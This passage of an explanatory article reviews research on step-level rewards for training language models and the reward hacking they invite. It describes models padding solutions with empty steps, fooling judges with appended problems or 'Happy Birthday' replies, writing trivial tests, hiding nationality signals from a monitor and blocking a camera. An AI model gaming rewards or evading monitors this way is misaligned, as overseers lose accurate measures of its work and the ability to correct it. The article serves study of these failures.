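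The effect of that last reward depends on which model's chance of success it measures. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) show in *Rewarding Progress* that if it is the chance of the model in training, the step rewards produce the same update as the final result alone. They therefore have a second model, the prover, finish the solutions. A very strong prover still reaches 60 dollars after the misreading, so writing "60 pencils" is not penalized. A very weak prover fails from every step, so its chance of success doesn't change either. With a suitable prover, adding these rewards to the outcome reward raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 models by more than 6% and made training five to six times as sample-efficient.

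The reward is still higher for any step that makes the right answer more likely, even if the step is unsound. Setlur and colleagues accept this because a model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer.

### How models collected the points

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added step scores to the reward for a correct answer and trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH. The model became less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers, because it learned to write many short, empty steps. One solution began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. The step "nothing" scored only 0.13 but still added to the total, which passed 146, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

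Gao and colleagues tried two remedies, and both stabilised training. One subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.5, "Understand pattern" earns 0 and "nothing" earns −0.37, so padding can lose points but never gain them. The other uses the difference between neighbouring scores as the reward, so most of the sum cancels however many steps there are. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), which also used step-based training, instead deducted 0.3 points when a model went in circles without reaching the answer, because models tend to repeat early steps that earn partial credit.

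Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested averaging most directly in *ScalePRM*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a 14-billion-parameter judge that explained and marked each step before giving a verdict on the whole solution. In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of correct steps and 60% was the verdict. The model solved one problem in 19 steps early in training, but later used 39 steps for the same problem, spreading simple additions over several lines. The training reward kept rising, but this version had the lowest test accuracy of the four ways they tried using the judge.

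Another version gave each correct step 1/K points, where K is the number of steps in the solution. A fully correct solution then earned 1 point however many steps it had, which removed the incentive to add steps. But the algorithm also subtracted the average step reward from every step, which favored solutions with fewer steps. If that average is 0.1, a fully correct ten-step solution is left with 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0 points, and a one-step solution with 0.9. The model began to put its entire solution into a single step.

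Models can also exploit judges that give only one verdict. When Rahman and colleagues used verdicts alone and set no rules for the format, the model appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the judge approved the answer because of it. Accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. This happened within 100 training steps with the judges that marked steps, and after about 400 with a judge that didn't. The comparison suggests that step-marking judges are easier to exploit, but it is only one experiment, and the trick had nothing to do with the number of steps.

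The explaining judge's verdicts worked well when combined with strict format rules. A model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on checked final answers. On three of the tests, models trained with the explaining judge averaged 41.1%, compared with 34.0% for a judge that marked steps without giving reasons and 33.5% for a judge that gave only a verdict. Giving reasons therefore made the judge far more useful than marking steps did.

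#### Scoring by the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared rewarding a model by the sum of its step scores with rewarding it by the lowest one. The scorer was trained on the human step labels that OpenAI collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and the main model was again Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With sums, training collapsed after 25 training steps. The scorer gave high scores to steps that planned a solution, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. By training step 80, its average over five tests was around 30, down from 39.5 at the start.

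With the lowest score, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps:

| Reward | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 |
| Checked final answers | 48.3 |
| Lowest step score | 49.3 |
| Lowest step score, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The version without checked answers broke down around training step 270. The model had started to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The scorer processes text from left to right and didn't detect that no solution would follow, so it didn't mark these replies as wrong. Checking the final answers to 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to prevent this in the main runs.

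The combined method's lead over checked answers alone is less certain than it looks in the table, because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 questions. On the other four tests, the lead averages only 0.6 points. But the combined method also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other starting models, so it probably does help.

### Wrong reasoning that scores well

Padding is fairly easy to spot and penalise. A harder problem is a scorer that gives high marks to reasoning that only looks right. In an example from *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), a scorer gave 0.973 out of 1 to a step requiring x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. That scorer was only choosing among answers, but a model trained on such scores can learn to produce more such steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes trained models whose steps look sound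 but have no bearing on the final answer.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tested whether a model would still exploit step scores if splitting steps couldn't raise its total. They multiplied the step scores, which lie between 0 and 1, so an extra step can't raise the product. A Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct model trained on this product still learned to get high scores for wrong answers. On problems that were hard for the model, it scored 0.51 with the scorer used in its training, while a model trained with their own method scored 0.20. A different scorer gave them 0.03 and 0.14, respectively. Both models got fewer than 2% of these answers right. The high-scoring wrong answers tended to be longer and to repeat certain stylistic words.

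#### Centring the scores of wrong answers

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called PROGRS that limits what a wrong answer can earn. In one of their examples, the model had to maximise an expression in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and got 0.75, when the true maximum is about 0.81. The argument was orderly, and its steps scored 0.736 on average after a small penalty for erratic scores. The wrong answers to that problem averaged 0.643, and PROGRS subtracts this average:

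bonus for a wrong answer = 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093

Wrong answers as a group thus earn nothing for their style, but the scores still rank them. Correct answers keep their full step scores.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with PROGRS and compared the results with those of DAPO, a variant of group-relative training that uses only final answers. With eight sampled answers per problem, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500, while DAPO reached 68.4% with eight and 69.7% with sixteen. Without the centring, PROGRS fell to 67.8%, so uncentred step scores were slightly worse than none. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS led on three tests but trailed one of the DAPO runs on the three competition tests. On AMC, PROGRS scored 57% and that DAPO run scored 66%.

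Centring also doesn't completely remove the incentive. If every answer to a problem is wrong, the outcome reward is the same for all of them, and training still makes the best-sounding one more likely.

#### Using step scores only when every answer fails

VeriGate consults the scorer only in that situation, much as Gan and colleagues did in their training experiment, and otherwise leaves ordinary GRPO unchanged.

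Agrawal and colleagues also ran versions without this gate and versions that combined the step scores into one product per answer. These are the averages over their six tests for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training signal | Step scores always | Step scores only when all answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| One product per answer | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Separate scores for the steps | 21.7 | 27.8 |

Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8. The gate made more difference than whether the steps were scored separately or their scores were combined. Without the gate, scoring the steps separately did less damage than combining the scores, which counts against the idea that fine-grained rewards are especially easy to exploit. The damage came from letting unreliable scores outweigh a reliable check.

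The gains over GRPO are modest. The abstract reports improvements of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but these are averages of relative gains. For the larger model, solving one more AIME problem out of thirty raises the score from 6.67% to 10%, which counts as a 50% improvement. The average gains are 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger, and more than two thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from AMC.

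VeriGate also goes back to summing scores. It credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so splitting steps can still raise the credit of the early ones. Agrawal and colleagues prove that their method is unaffected by any change that shifts or rescales all the scores for a problem equally, but padding one answer doesn't do that. The gate limits how often such padding can increase credit.

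### Students who work to the criteria

Teachers face a similar problem. The education researcher Harry Torrance argued in *Assessment as Learning?* (2007) that explicit criteria and intensive coaching helped more students in English post-school education gain qualifications, but that "criteria compliance" was replacing learning. The study relied largely on reports from students and staff. It didn't compare these students with similar students who had vaguer criteria, so it can't show that detailed criteria made anyone learn less.

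In the tutoring studies Kulik and Fletcher collected, as with the two scorers in VeriGate, the apparent gain depended heavily on who set the test. Students gained much less on standardised tests than on tests written for the study. But they still gained slightly on the standardised tests, whereas the model trained on the product of step scores did worse than its comparison model on the independent scorer.

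Students can also learn what good work involves just by reading the criteria, whereas a model in ordinary reward training receives only the score.

### The argument for approving each step

Some researchers think rewarding outcomes is the greater danger. An outcome reward favours any plan that works, including plans people would have rejected had they understood them. For instance, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers the untested conjecture that rewarding final answers teaches models to guess the answer to a science question and then check the guess.

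*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published by the research organisation Ought in 2022, makes the general argument that rewards for outcomes are easier to exploit than rewards for steps. People can't fully specify what they want from a long plan, so they reward measurable signs that it went well. A sufficiently capable system will raise those measurements in whatever way is easiest, which could include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If people instead reward each step because they understand what it contributes, tampering is not rewarded unless someone approves it. Ought's example of trusting something before seeing its outcomes is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work before launch because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

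Ought also expected this approach to help with questions whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over decades. But it conceded that training on the final result nearly always improves the measured result, and that such training had displaced more structured systems in image recognition and language processing. OpenAI was more hopeful. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggests that, if the results in mathematics generalise, step-level supervision may both perform better and be better aligned.

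#### Rewarding only the step at hand

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the argument into a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be:

ordinary credit for step i = r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

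MONA credit for step i = r_i + approval_i

An early step that sets up a later trick therefore earns no reward from the trick's success. The overseer has to avoid approving of the setup, but doesn't have to detect the trick itself.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- **Writing tests, then code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming task and then a program, which earned points for passing those tests. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but very simple tests that a poor program could pass. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.
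- **Assessing loans.** The same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without that information. It never named the nationality, but described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.
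- **Pushing boxes.** In a small grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the round when it saw this happen. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

A monitor in the loan experiment penalised any mention of nationality but found almost none. Penalising the content of a model's reasoning can change the wording without changing the model's conduct. In this experiment, though, the penalty may not have caused the model to hide the information. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality through its tone.

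#### What the protection depends on

The approval has to be based on foresight rather than observed results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the results of letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, the hidden signals returned. This rules out step scores from rollouts and conflicts with the remedy for padding, which is to reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success. That remedy stops a model from earning points for empty steps, but it also makes every step's reward depend on the outcome. A plan that works then earns credit from its first move, even if people would reject it.

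MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. Without any earlier setup, a program can pass its tests by listing the expected outputs, and a reply can win approval through flattery. The scorers that rewarded impossible inequalities and "Happy Birthday" failed in this way. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, so the protection depends on how well people can judge individual steps.

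MONA's drawback is that a model can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Models trained with MONA almost by definition earn less measured reward than models trained the ordinary way, and in January 2025 its designers advised against using it on the systems of the time, for which they thought monitoring was enough. They meant it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. The experiments tested much simpler behaviour, since the two with language models had only two steps each.
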